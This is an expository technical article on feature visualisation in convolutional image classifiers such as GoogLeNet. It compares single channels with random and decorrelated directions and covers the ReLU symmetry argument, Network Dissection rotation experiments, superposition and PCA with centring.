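# Choosing the activation basis in feature visualisation: single neurons and decorrelated directions

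## Background: what is visualised, and what a basis is

Feature visualisation is a way of studying a trained neural network by constructing an image that activates a chosen part of it as strongly as possible. If the image is full of wheels, that is evidence that the part responds to wheels. The target is usually a single unit, because units are easy to list and address. But any weighted combination of units in the same layer can also be a target, and there are infinitely many combinations. Studying what a layer represents therefore requires choosing which targets to visualise, and a basis is a systematic way of choosing them.

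### A layer as a block of numbers

Much of the work on this choice uses one image classifier, GoogLeNet, which many later papers call InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this convolutional network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each layer applies a set of small filters at every position of the grid it receives from the previous layer. Each application gives one number, the activation, which is high where the local patch matches the filter's pattern. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activations that leave the layer are never negative.

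Layer 4c, near the middle of GoogLeNet, turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns with 512 numbers at each grid point, or 100,352 numbers in total. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes these numbers as a cube, with position along two axes and the 512 filters along the third, and the cube can be sliced in several ways.

A channel is the slice of activations that one filter produces across all positions, here a sheet of 14 × 14 = 196 numbers. When OpenAI introduced Microscope, an online catalogue of feature visualisations, its example of a claim that others might want to check was that channel 447 of layer 4c is a car detector, built from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b. If the claim is right, a photograph with a car in the lower left corner should produce high numbers in the lower left of the sheet and low numbers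 elsewhere.

If we also fix the position, say at row 11, column 3, we are left with a single number, the activation of one spatial neuron. The 196 spatial neurons in a channel share a filter and differ only in which part of the photograph they take as input. Papers often use "neuron" for either a channel or a spatial neuron, so it helps to check which one an author means.

The remaining slice takes all 512 channels at one position. This is an activation vector, the layer's complete output for one patch of the image. Each photograph yields 196 of these vectors, and they are the raw data for most of what follows. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million training photographs through GoogLeNet and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. At layer 4c, the result is a table with a million rows and 512 columns.

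### Making an image by gradient ascent

Let $x$ be an image and $f(x)$ the activation of interest, for example that of one spatial neuron. Feature visualisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

the image for which $f$ is largest. No one can solve this directly for a deep network, so the computer searches. It starts from random noise, runs the noise through the network and reads off $f$. Backpropagation, the routine that computes derivatives in a network, then gives the change in $f$ that a slight change in each pixel would cause. The computer shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises $f$, and repeats:

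$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out, this closely resembles training, except that training changes the weights and here the weights stay fixed while the image changes. The search climbs to a local peak, which need not be the highest one, and a different starting image may lead to a different picture.

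One could instead look through a large collection of photographs for those that excite the unit most. But a photograph of a bird on a branch, to use an example from Nguyen and colleagues, does not show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. An optimised image is less ambiguous because optimisation adds what raises $f$.

The method goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which called it activation maximisation and required the image to keep a fixed norm (overall size). For example, a first-layer unit's input is a weighted sum of the pixels, so without this condition, scaling up the right image would raise the sum without limit. With the norm fixed, the best image is a scaled copy of the unit's own filter. The networks were small and had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or patches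 of natural images of 12 × 12. For a given unit, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels the starts no longer agreed, and Erhan and colleagues wondered whether to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit for larger images at all.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the approach to convolutional image classifiers. With larger images, gradient ascent on a modern classifier tends to produce high-frequency noise unless it is constrained further. This noise strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a human viewer. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) got clearer pictures by combining several regularisers, which steer the search away from unnatural images. By 2017, the results were good enough for *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert) to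 publish an image for every channel in GoogLeNet's main layers. Its appendix shows channels in layer 4c for palm trees, wheels, houses and dogs on leashes.

### From units to directions

An activation vector in layer 4c is a list of 512 numbers, and one can treat such a list as a point in a space with 512 axes, one per channel. This is the layer's activation space. A direction in it is a vector $v$ of length 1, in other words a recipe for mixing channels: so much of the first, so much of the second, possibly a negative amount of the third. The dot product

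$$h \cdot v = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_{512} v_{512}$$

measures how far an activation vector $h$ extends along $v$. To visualise a direction, one sets $f(x) = h(x) \cdot v$, with $h(x)$ the activation vector that image $x$ produces at some chosen position. The rest of the procedure stays as it was.

If $v$ has a 1 in place 447 and zeros everywhere else, then $h \cdot v$ equals $h_{447}$, and the procedure visualises channel 447. A channel is thus a direction with a single non-zero entry, so choosing a unit is a special case of choosing a direction. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the problem in terms of directions in 2017 and wrote that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

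A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to build every vector in the space in exactly one way. It has as many directions as the space has dimensions, so a basis for layer 4c has 512. The neuron basis consists of the 512 directions that each point along one channel. Two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. If all the directions in a basis are orthogonal to one another, the amount of each in a vector is its dot product with that vector, but this is not true otherwise.

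A change of basis gives an activation vector new coordinates without changing the network. For example, in a layer with two channels, the activation vector (3, 4) has coordinates 3 and 4 in the neuron basis. Along two other orthogonal directions, the sum direction $s = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the difference direction $d = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the same vector has coordinates $7/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.95$ and $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$. The second coordinate is negative even though neither channel can be. Since the coordinate along a mixed direction can be positive or negative, a researcher may want a picture for each sign.

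*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses an analogy to explain why the choice of basis might matter. The 26 letters are a basis for written English, but a list of common words tells a learner more about what English can express. The analogy is limited because the axes of a convolutional layer are less arbitrary than those of many other spaces. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) contrast convolutional layers with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Multiplying an embedding by an invertible matrix and reversing the change in the next layer's weights gives an identical model. In a convolutional layer, the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which breaks this symmetry and may encourage features to align with channels during training. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged, but they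 stress that this doesn't guarantee alignment and that features often fail to align.

### Correlated channels

Two quantities are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, as temperature and ice-cream sales do. For channels, the evidence comes from a table of activation vectors like the one with a million rows. The covariance of channels $i$ and $j$ is the average, over all rows, of

$$(h_i - \mu_i)(h_j - \mu_j),$$

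where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the two channels' averages. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. A wheel channel and a car-window channel will probably correlate, since photographs that contain wheels so often contain car windows. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that many channels act together in this way and that it is often most useful to think of them as one unit.

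The axes of the neuron basis are orthogonal whatever the data, but the activations along them can still be strongly correlated. The table below gives four invented activation vectors in a layer with two channels, A and B, and their coordinates along $s$ and $d$.

| Activation vector | Channel A | Channel B | Along $s$ | Along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
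| Third | 3 | 4 | 4.95 | −0.71 |
| Fourth | 4 | 3 | 4.95 | 0.71 |

Channels A and B each have variance 1.25 and their covariance is 0.75, so their correlation is 0.6. The covariance between $s$ and $d$ is zero, and knowing that a vector is high on $s$ doesn't help predict its value on $d$. Most of the variance is now along $s$ (2.0, against 0.5 along $d$). So $s$ and $d$ form a decorrelated basis for these data, though they might not for other data, because covariance depends on the images in the table as well as on the network.

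### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated patterns. The standard example is channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) rules out a hidden common factor, because the visualisations contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. Other cases are less clear, such as the channels in the same layer that respond to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which look alike (appendix to *Feature Visualization*).

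*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes, training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not coincide. They can differ in two ways, which have different consequences for the choice of basis.

In the milder case, the features are only rotated relative to the channels. Suppose a layer with two channels represents two features, one along $s$ and one along $d$. Both channels then respond to both features and look polysemantic, but a change of basis separates the features completely.

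The harder case is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has channels. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with colours. A flat sheet of paper has two dimensions, but it can hold three arrows, for red, green and blue, each at 120 degrees to the others. Every mixture of the three colours then has a place on the sheet, but the arrows are not orthogonal. Each has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two, so pure red also registers as −1/2 on green and blue. Different colours can also fall on the same point, as dark red (one third red, no green, no blue) and salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) do. These collisions disappear if no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients.

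In a network, the corresponding condition is sparsity: few features are active at once. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

A basis of two directions cannot give each of three colours its own direction, and a basis for a layer with 512 channels cannot do so for several thousand features. Decorrelating the activations does not help, because a decorrelated basis has no more directions than the neuron basis. It therefore matters in practice how far real layers are in superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with synthetic data and called it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Four years later, Ivanitskiy and colleagues write of ample evidence from trained models, though most of what they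 cite comes from word embeddings and language models, not image classifiers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that superposition may cause some of the polysemantic neurons that researchers find in practice, and this cautious view still seems right for vision.

### Two uses of "decorrelated"

The word "decorrelated" has two meanings in this literature, sometimes in the same article. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert use it for the image parameterisation, the coordinates in which the search adjusts the picture. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are correlated, and so are the red, green and blue values of a pixel. Olah and his colleagues therefore ran gradient ascent on Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours, which gave better-looking images sooner. This changes the path the search takes through image space but does not change the target $f$. Most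 of the pictures they made this way show ordinary single channels.

The other meaning concerns directions in activation space, as with $s$ and $d$ above, and is the one that matters for the choice of basis. Decorrelation in this sense changes the optimisation target to a different mixture of channels. The two kinds of decorrelation are independent, so one can optimise an image for a decorrelated direction in plain pixels, or for a single channel in decorrelated image coordinates. When a paper or piece of software offers a "decorrelate" option, it helps to check whether it applies to the image or to the activations.

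## Deciding whether single channels are good enough

Single channels are convenient to start with because they require no computation before making the first image. Anyone who uses other directions also has to justify choosing them.

There is also a theoretical argument for channels, based on the ReLU, and experimental evidence, most of which compares channels with random directions. Such a comparison can show that channels are better than chance, but not whether a carefully chosen set of directions would be better still.

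### Why a ReLU can make the channel axes special

The activations between two purely linear layers have no special axes, for the same reason as word embeddings. If the layers have the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, then for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x,$$

so the weights $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ serve equally well. A single channel in one version is a blend of many channels in the other, and an image of it would show little more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

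A ReLU between the two layers blocks most of these rewritings, which makes the channel basis privileged in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. In a layer with two channels, a ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, −3) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the vectors to the sum and difference directions $s$ and $d$, they become (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 2.83), and the ReLU maps them to (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.83). The next layer then receives two different inputs instead of the same input twice, and no invertible matrix can map both to the same vector.

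Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which rewritings survive. For a function $\sigma$ that acts on each channel separately, they looked for every invertible matrix $A$ with an invertible partner $B$ such that

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

If $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, every invertible $A$ qualifies. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $A$ qualifies only if it reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number. If $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, which maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, $A$ can only reorder the channels.

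These permitted changes always map each channel axis to a channel axis. Godfrey and colleagues prove that, up to sign, any finite set of directions that the changes map to itself can contain only channel axes. With two channels, for example, repeatedly doubling only the first moves the direction (1, 1) to (2, 1), then to (4, 1), and so on without end, while (1, 0) stays on its own line. So if the ReLU alone determines a finite list of directions, those directions must be channels.

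They checked the algebra on a small five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They transformed one layer's output just before the ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for 50 more passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation only reordered and rescaled channels than when it was a random rotation.

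All this makes the channels special to the network, but not necessarily meaningful to a person. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry argument also leaves out weight decay and other influences of training. In another experiment, they joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another with the same architecture but a different random start. If training always produced the same channels, differing only in order and scale, reordering and rescaling them would make the two halves fit. Reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy by less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tested, but an unrestricted linear map between the halves barely reduced it. This suggests that the two networks share a good deal at the level of channels, but that some of what they share appears only in mixtures of channels.

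### Random directions that look meaningful

Well before this analysis, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the habit of interpreting single units. They did not synthesise images. Instead they searched a set $\mathcal{I}$ of held-out images, which the network had not seen in training, for those that excited a unit most:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle.$$

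Here $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector, the angle brackets stand for the dot product, and $e_i$ is the direction of unit $i$. They then repeated the search with a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$.

One of their networks was a convolutional classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The images that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. Random directions gave similar results, such as a set of digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers repeated the search with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and photographs from ImageNet, the collection it was trained on. The images for random directions again seemed as coherent as those for units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations"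 of them, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

The paper's claim that random directions are as interpretable as single units rests on inspection. If it were true, a catalogue of channels would be one arbitrary sample from a huge supply of equally good directions. For MNIST, the paper shows four units and four random directions, with no count of how many directions looked incoherent and no independent raters. The descriptions are also loose. One unit is described as responding to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. Several rows consist mostly of the digit 2, and a viewer can always find some stroke that ten 2s share.

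Judging a direction by its top few images has a further weakness. These images are the extreme of its range, and they can be similar to one another even if the next thousand are not.

### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a count instead of inspection in *Network Dissection*. They merged five collections of labelled images into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts across objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, and a pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

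The method treats each unit as an attempt to outline a concept. For unit $k$, it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the labelled image and marks the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. The region that people labelled with concept $c$ is $L_c(x)$. The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over the images:

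$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 60 pixels, and the two regions share 40 pixels. The combined area is 120 pixels, so the score is 40/120, or one third. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector only for its highest-scoring concept, and only if that score exceeded 0.04. They summarised a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units detect.

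A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because the marked region is small by design. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5% of them, the score cannot exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel is correct. Changing the threshold affected the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Bau and colleagues tested Szegedy's claim on an AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and replaced each activation vector $f(x)$ in the last convolutional layer, conv5, with $Qf(x)$. Each new unit is a random mixture of the layer's 256 channels, and the new directions are still orthogonal. If concepts lie along most directions, the rotation should change which concepts the units detect but not how many. If training aligns concepts with channels, the rotated units should detect fewer.

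After the full rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the channels unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is the full rotation. A chart in *Network Dissection* plots the counts at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, by type of concept. The counts fall as the rotation grows, though the paper states a figure only for the full rotation. Zhou, Bau and Torralba report counts without rotation in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. In an AlexNet trained on Places, 81 of the 256 units in conv5 detected objects, covering 40 different objects. In one trained on ImageNet, 49 units covered 21 different objects.

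The rotation destroys no information, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ reverses it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed this by retraining the layers above a rotated copy of the representation, which reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. Godfrey's small networks did perform worse with random rotations, but those were applied before the ReLU, whereas this one was applied after it, where the next layer can compensate. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a related collection with 365 kinds of scene. Both networks lost detectors, and the Places network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

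The same paper shows how inspection could have misled Szegedy and colleagues. For each of five concepts, it compares the best single channel with the best of the random mixtures. The channel was usually the better detector, judged both by eye and by score. For heads, the mixture's top images looked so consistent that an observer who saw only those would have called it a good head detector, but it scored lower than the channel over the whole dataset.

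The two results are partly compatible. An 80% loss leaves a fifth of the detectors, so a search among random directions will still find some good ones. The layers may also differ, since Szegedy and colleagues wrote about the last feature layer and Bau and colleagues tested the last convolutional layer. But the count does refute the claim that there is no difference at all between single channels and random directions.

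### What a fixed list of concepts misses

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are labelled in its dataset, Broden. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit scores badly if it matches something people would recognise but Broden doesn't contain. Their survey of human raters suggests how much this matters. The raters found 194 of the 256 units in conv5 interpretable, and for those units they accepted 71% of the method's labels, against 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple patterns, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has only 47 textures and 11 colours, compared with 584 classes of objects.

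A rotated direction might therefore respond to a coherent pattern and still count as a failure because the pattern has no name. The same can happen to a channel, so gaps in the list don't by themselves explain the drop. But they do limit the conclusion to concepts with English names, which tend to align with channels. The experiment provides little evidence about patterns without names.

The scoring also uses only the highest activations, so a concept at the negative end of a rotated axis does not count. This could explain only part of the drop. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the negative ends should contribute about as many detectors as the positive ends. Including them would at most double the count, from about 20% to about 40% of the channels' count.

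Counting only each unit's best label makes channels look better than they are, because a unit that responds to unrelated patterns can pass as a detector of one of them. In a GoogLeNet trained on Places365, for example, unit 225 of layer 4e responds to horses and dogs, but the method lists it as a dog detector with a score of 0.152. Unit 759 responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and the method lists it as an aeroplane detector with a score of 0.144. A network can therefore have many detectors even if many of its units are polysemantic.

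### Removing the ReLU

If the ReLU causes concepts to align with channels, the alignment should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was ResNet-50, which is built from blocks whose output is added to their input. This running sum, called the residual stream, passes through a ReLU after each addition. For the second network, they trained a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, and it reached 76.1% accuracy. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function at that point.

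| Network | Activation function where the test took place | Detectors as the rotation grows |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | ReLU | Fall, by 80% at full rotation |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fall |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | Stay about the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rise |

A random rotation makes the units of ResNet-50 harder to label in the version with the ReLU, but in the version without it the channels are no easier to label than random mixtures. The symmetry argument predicts this difference. Szegedy and colleagues had claimed that the second result holds for networks in general. The experiments on AlexNet give no reason to expect channels in the residual stream of a modern network to be easier to label than random mixtures.

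The evidence is only suggestive, though. The networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so there was less alignment to lose. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but took the ordinary one's weights from elsewhere. The rise in ConvNeXt is also unexplained. If no axes are special, rotation should make no difference, but the channels did worse than random directions. The researchers saw a similar rise in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50. Something other than the symmetry of the activation function must affect how concepts line up with channels.

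Batch normalisation may be one such influence. It is a common training technique that adjusts each channel to a standard mean and variance. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors dropped considerably. They suggested that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations and so lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. They used the word loosely, because adjusting channels one at a time does not remove the correlations between them. Godfrey and colleagues show that batch normalisation adds more ways of rescaling channels to the permitted changes, but no rotations. The cause of the drop in detectors is still uncertain.

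### Mixed units and chosen directions

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took a position between Szegedy's and Bau's. In their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels do. They published synthesised images for several random directions, next to photographs that excite them. These examples show that interpretable random directions exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked them by hand for being interpretable. Bau's count is better evidence of how common they are.

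The same article also gives a reason to doubt that single channels are good enough. Ordinary gradient ascent produces one image per unit, which can hide that the unit responds to several things. Olah and his colleagues therefore optimised several images together and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For unit 55 of layer 4e (mixed4e in their notation), the standard example of a polysemantic unit, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. They took such units as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right way to divide up a network.

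Optimising a set of images to differ from one another needs some care, because it can introduce features unrelated to the unit. Photographs that strongly excite the unit are a useful check. For example, a single optimised image suggested that a unit in layer 4a detects the tops of dogs' heads. The varied images suggested that it detects fur texture instead, and the photographs were broadly consistent with this, though they included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

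Unit 55 is compatible with everything that Bau and colleagues found, because channels can match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do and still mix concepts that another direction would separate. Random directions are easy to improve on. In a layer with 512 channels, a random direction's dot product with any given feature direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Channels only need to lie somewhat closer to the features than that to match concepts more often.

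Suppose a layer has two channels and two orthogonal features, each 10 degrees away from a channel. Each channel then has a dot product of 0.98 with its nearest feature and 0.17 with the other. The channels separate the features better than most random rotations would, but turning both axes by 10 degrees would separate them completely.

Bau's gradual rotation doesn't rule out a better basis of this kind near the channels. It shows that the number of detectors falls along the path towards one random basis, but a rotation in 256 dimensions has $256 \times 255 / 2 = 32{,}640$ degrees of freedom, so a random path will almost certainly miss a particular improvement.

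Deliberately chosen combinations of units can be meaningful. When Olah and his colleagues added together a unit that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics, the optimised image was a black-and-white mosaic. But they already knew what both units did, and finding good combinations is much harder without that knowledge. We need direct comparisons to tell whether principal components or learned dictionaries improve on channels.

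For a layer that ends in a ReLU, the evidence favours starting with channels and looking at several varied images and some strongly activating photographs for each. Channels are good enough if those relevant to the purpose each show a single coherent pattern in both the images and the photographs. If many of them look like unit 55, or if the layer has no elementwise nonlinearity, there is a good reason to compute other directions. As a modest control, a researcher can make images for some random directions in the same layer, using the same settings, and ask people to describe all the images without knowing which are which. If people find the random directions as coherent as the channels, the coherence of the channel images is not evidence that the channel basis is special.

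## Computing decorrelated directions from activations

The simplest alternative to channels is to derive directions from the layer's own activations. A researcher records how the layer responds to many photographs, then computes directions along which those responses are uncorrelated. The algebra is standard, but the researcher still has to make several choices that affect what the resulting images show.

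### Collecting the activation vectors

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) ran a million random photographs through GoogLeNet up to the layer they wanted to study. From each photograph they kept the activation vector at one random position, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* had done. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix $A$ with one row per photograph and one column per channel.

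The main reason for keeping only one position per photograph is memory. At layer 4c, the activations at all 196 positions of a million photographs are about 100 billion numbers, or 400 gigabytes at four bytes each, while one position per photograph needs about 2 gigabytes. Patches of the same photograph also tend to look alike, so a second patch usually adds less information than a second photograph.

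Dey and colleagues chose the position at random because always taking the centre would favour whatever people tend to put in the middle of a picture. They also left out the outermost positions, where the edge of the image distorts the activations. That leaves 144 positions on a 14 × 14 grid.

A million photographs may be more than necessary. For activation atlases, 100,000 were often sufficient, though filling a map is a different task from estimating covariances. There is also a hard minimum. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains that a table with $n$ rows can have non-zero variance along at most $n-1$ orthogonal directions once the mean is subtracted. With 300 photographs and 512 channels, at least 213 directions would have zero variance for lack of data.

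### From the table to the directions

The next step is to subtract from each column its mean, so that $A$ holds deviations from the average activation. The singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors the table into three matrices:

$$A = U S V^T.$$

For layer 4c, the directions we want are the 512 columns of $V$, $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_{512}$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. $S$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. The columns of $U$ are also orthogonal unit vectors, each with one entry per photograph.

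To see that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, multiply both sides by $V$. Since $V^TV = I$, the coordinates of all the photographs along the new directions are $AV = US$, and their covariance matrix is

$$\frac{(AV)^T(AV)}{n-1} = \frac{S\,U^TU\,S}{n-1} = \frac{S^2}{n-1}.$$

This matrix is diagonal, so any two directions have zero covariance, and the variance along $v_i$ is $s_i^2/(n-1)$.

We can check the method on the four invented vectors from the background section, (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Subtracting the mean (2.5, 2.5) leaves (−1.5, −0.5), (−0.5, −1.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The SVD returns the sum direction $s$ and the difference direction $d$, with singular values 2.83 and 1.41. Dividing the squared singular values by $n-1$ gives variances of 8/3 and 2/3. The earlier values were 2.0 and 0.5 because that calculation divided by $n$, but the difference is negligible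 with a million rows.

This procedure is principal component analysis (PCA), which statisticians usually introduce in another way. They look for the unit vector $v$ along which the data vary most. If $\Sigma = A^TA/(n-1)$ is the covariance matrix of the channels, the variance along $v$ is $v^T\Sigma v$. Maximising it subject to $v^Tv = 1$, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives

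$$\Sigma v = \lambda v.$$

So $v$ must be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, a vector that $\Sigma$ only stretches, and the stretching factor $\lambda$ equals the variance along it. Substituting the SVD gives $\Sigma = V\,\frac{S^2}{n-1}\,V^T$, so the columns of $V$ are these eigenvectors. The activations vary most along the first column, the second has the largest variance among directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the name "principal component" for the coordinates $AV$, but many people also use it for the directions.

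Because of this equivalence, a program can keep running totals of the activations and of their products instead of storing the whole table. It then builds the 512 × 512 matrix $\Sigma$ from these totals and computes its eigenvectors. This lets it include every position of every photograph without running out of memory.

A principal component $v_i$ can be visualised like any other direction, by maximising $f(x) = h(x) \cdot v_i$. Subtracting the mean from $h(x)$ would change $f$ by the same amount for every image, so it does not affect gradient ascent.

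### Centring and the mean direction

Some software and some papers apply the SVD to the raw table, without subtracting the mean. Jolliffe and Cadima regret that people in some fields use the name "SVD" only for this version. Without centring, the first direction no longer maximises the variance. It maximises the average of $(h \cdot v)^2$, which can be large simply because the activations are far from zero. If $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and both matrices use division by $n$, then

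$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} h(x)\,h(x)^T = \Sigma + \mu\mu^T.$$

The extra term $\mu\mu^T$ favours directions close to the mean. This matters a great deal after a ReLU, because activations are never negative, so every channel that ever fires has a positive mean.

For example, the vectors (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1) differ only along $d$, so the centred SVD returns $d$ first. The uncentred SVD returns $s$ first, because the squared coordinates add up to 50 along $s$ and only 10 along $d$. But all four vectors have the same coordinate along $s$, 3.54, so an image made for this direction would show only what the four patches have in common.

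*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls it a "folk theorem" that the first uncentred direction nearly equals the mean direction when the mean is large. It also states that centring leaves the directions unchanged when the first centred direction is parallel to the mean. This is true of the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3), so both versions return $s$ and then $d$, and only the first singular value differs (7.62 without centring, 2.83 with it). *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) proves a more general bound. Ignoring signs, the cosine of the angle between the first centred and first uncentred directions is at least the cosine of the angle between the first centred direction and the mean. In the earlier example, the second cosine is zero, so the bound places no limit on the angle between the two first directions, which are in fact perpendicular.

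Skipping centring often puts only one direction in the wrong place in the list. If the first uncentred direction is exactly parallel to the mean, both versions return the same set of directions, and only the position of that one can differ. Centring ranks it by its variance alone, whereas without centring the size of the mean also raises its rank. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the first uncentred direction was almost parallel to the mean in practice, and that centring made little difference to its results. Centring takes almost no computation, though, and it removes any doubt about whether the mean has affected the directions.

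It also changes what a coordinate means. Dey and colleagues point out that zero on a principal component stands for the average activation vector, and its two ends stand for opposite departures from that average. A low coordinate therefore means "less than usual", not the absence of a pattern.

### Which activations go into the table

The table can hold activations from before or after the ReLU. A ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so activations recorded before it contain variation that the next layer never receives. This variation influences the covariances and can turn the principal components towards differences that don't affect the rest of the network. Recording activations after the ReLU makes more sense for studying what the layer passes on.

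The disadvantage is that activations after a ReLU cannot go below zero. Moving five units from a mean of (2.5, 2.5) in the negative direction of $d$ gives (−1.04, 6.04), which no image can produce. An image for the far end of a component can then only approximate it. The visualisation should use activations from the same place in the network as those in the table, because a direction computed before the ReLU is a different target when applied after it.

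Another option is to average each channel over all positions, so that a row describes a whole photograph instead of a patch. Averaging can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose half the photographs are landscapes, half sky and half grass, and the rest are indoor scenes with neither. One channel equals 1 on patches of sky, another equals 1 on patches of grass, and both are otherwise 0. Across patches, the two channels are never active together, and their correlation is −1/3. Averaged over each image, both are 0.5 in every landscape and 0 indoors, so their correlation is +1. Averages therefore give directions for whole scenes, such as "outdoors", while single positions give directions for what appears in a patch. Single positions are the better match when the visualisation is meant to excite the layer at one position.

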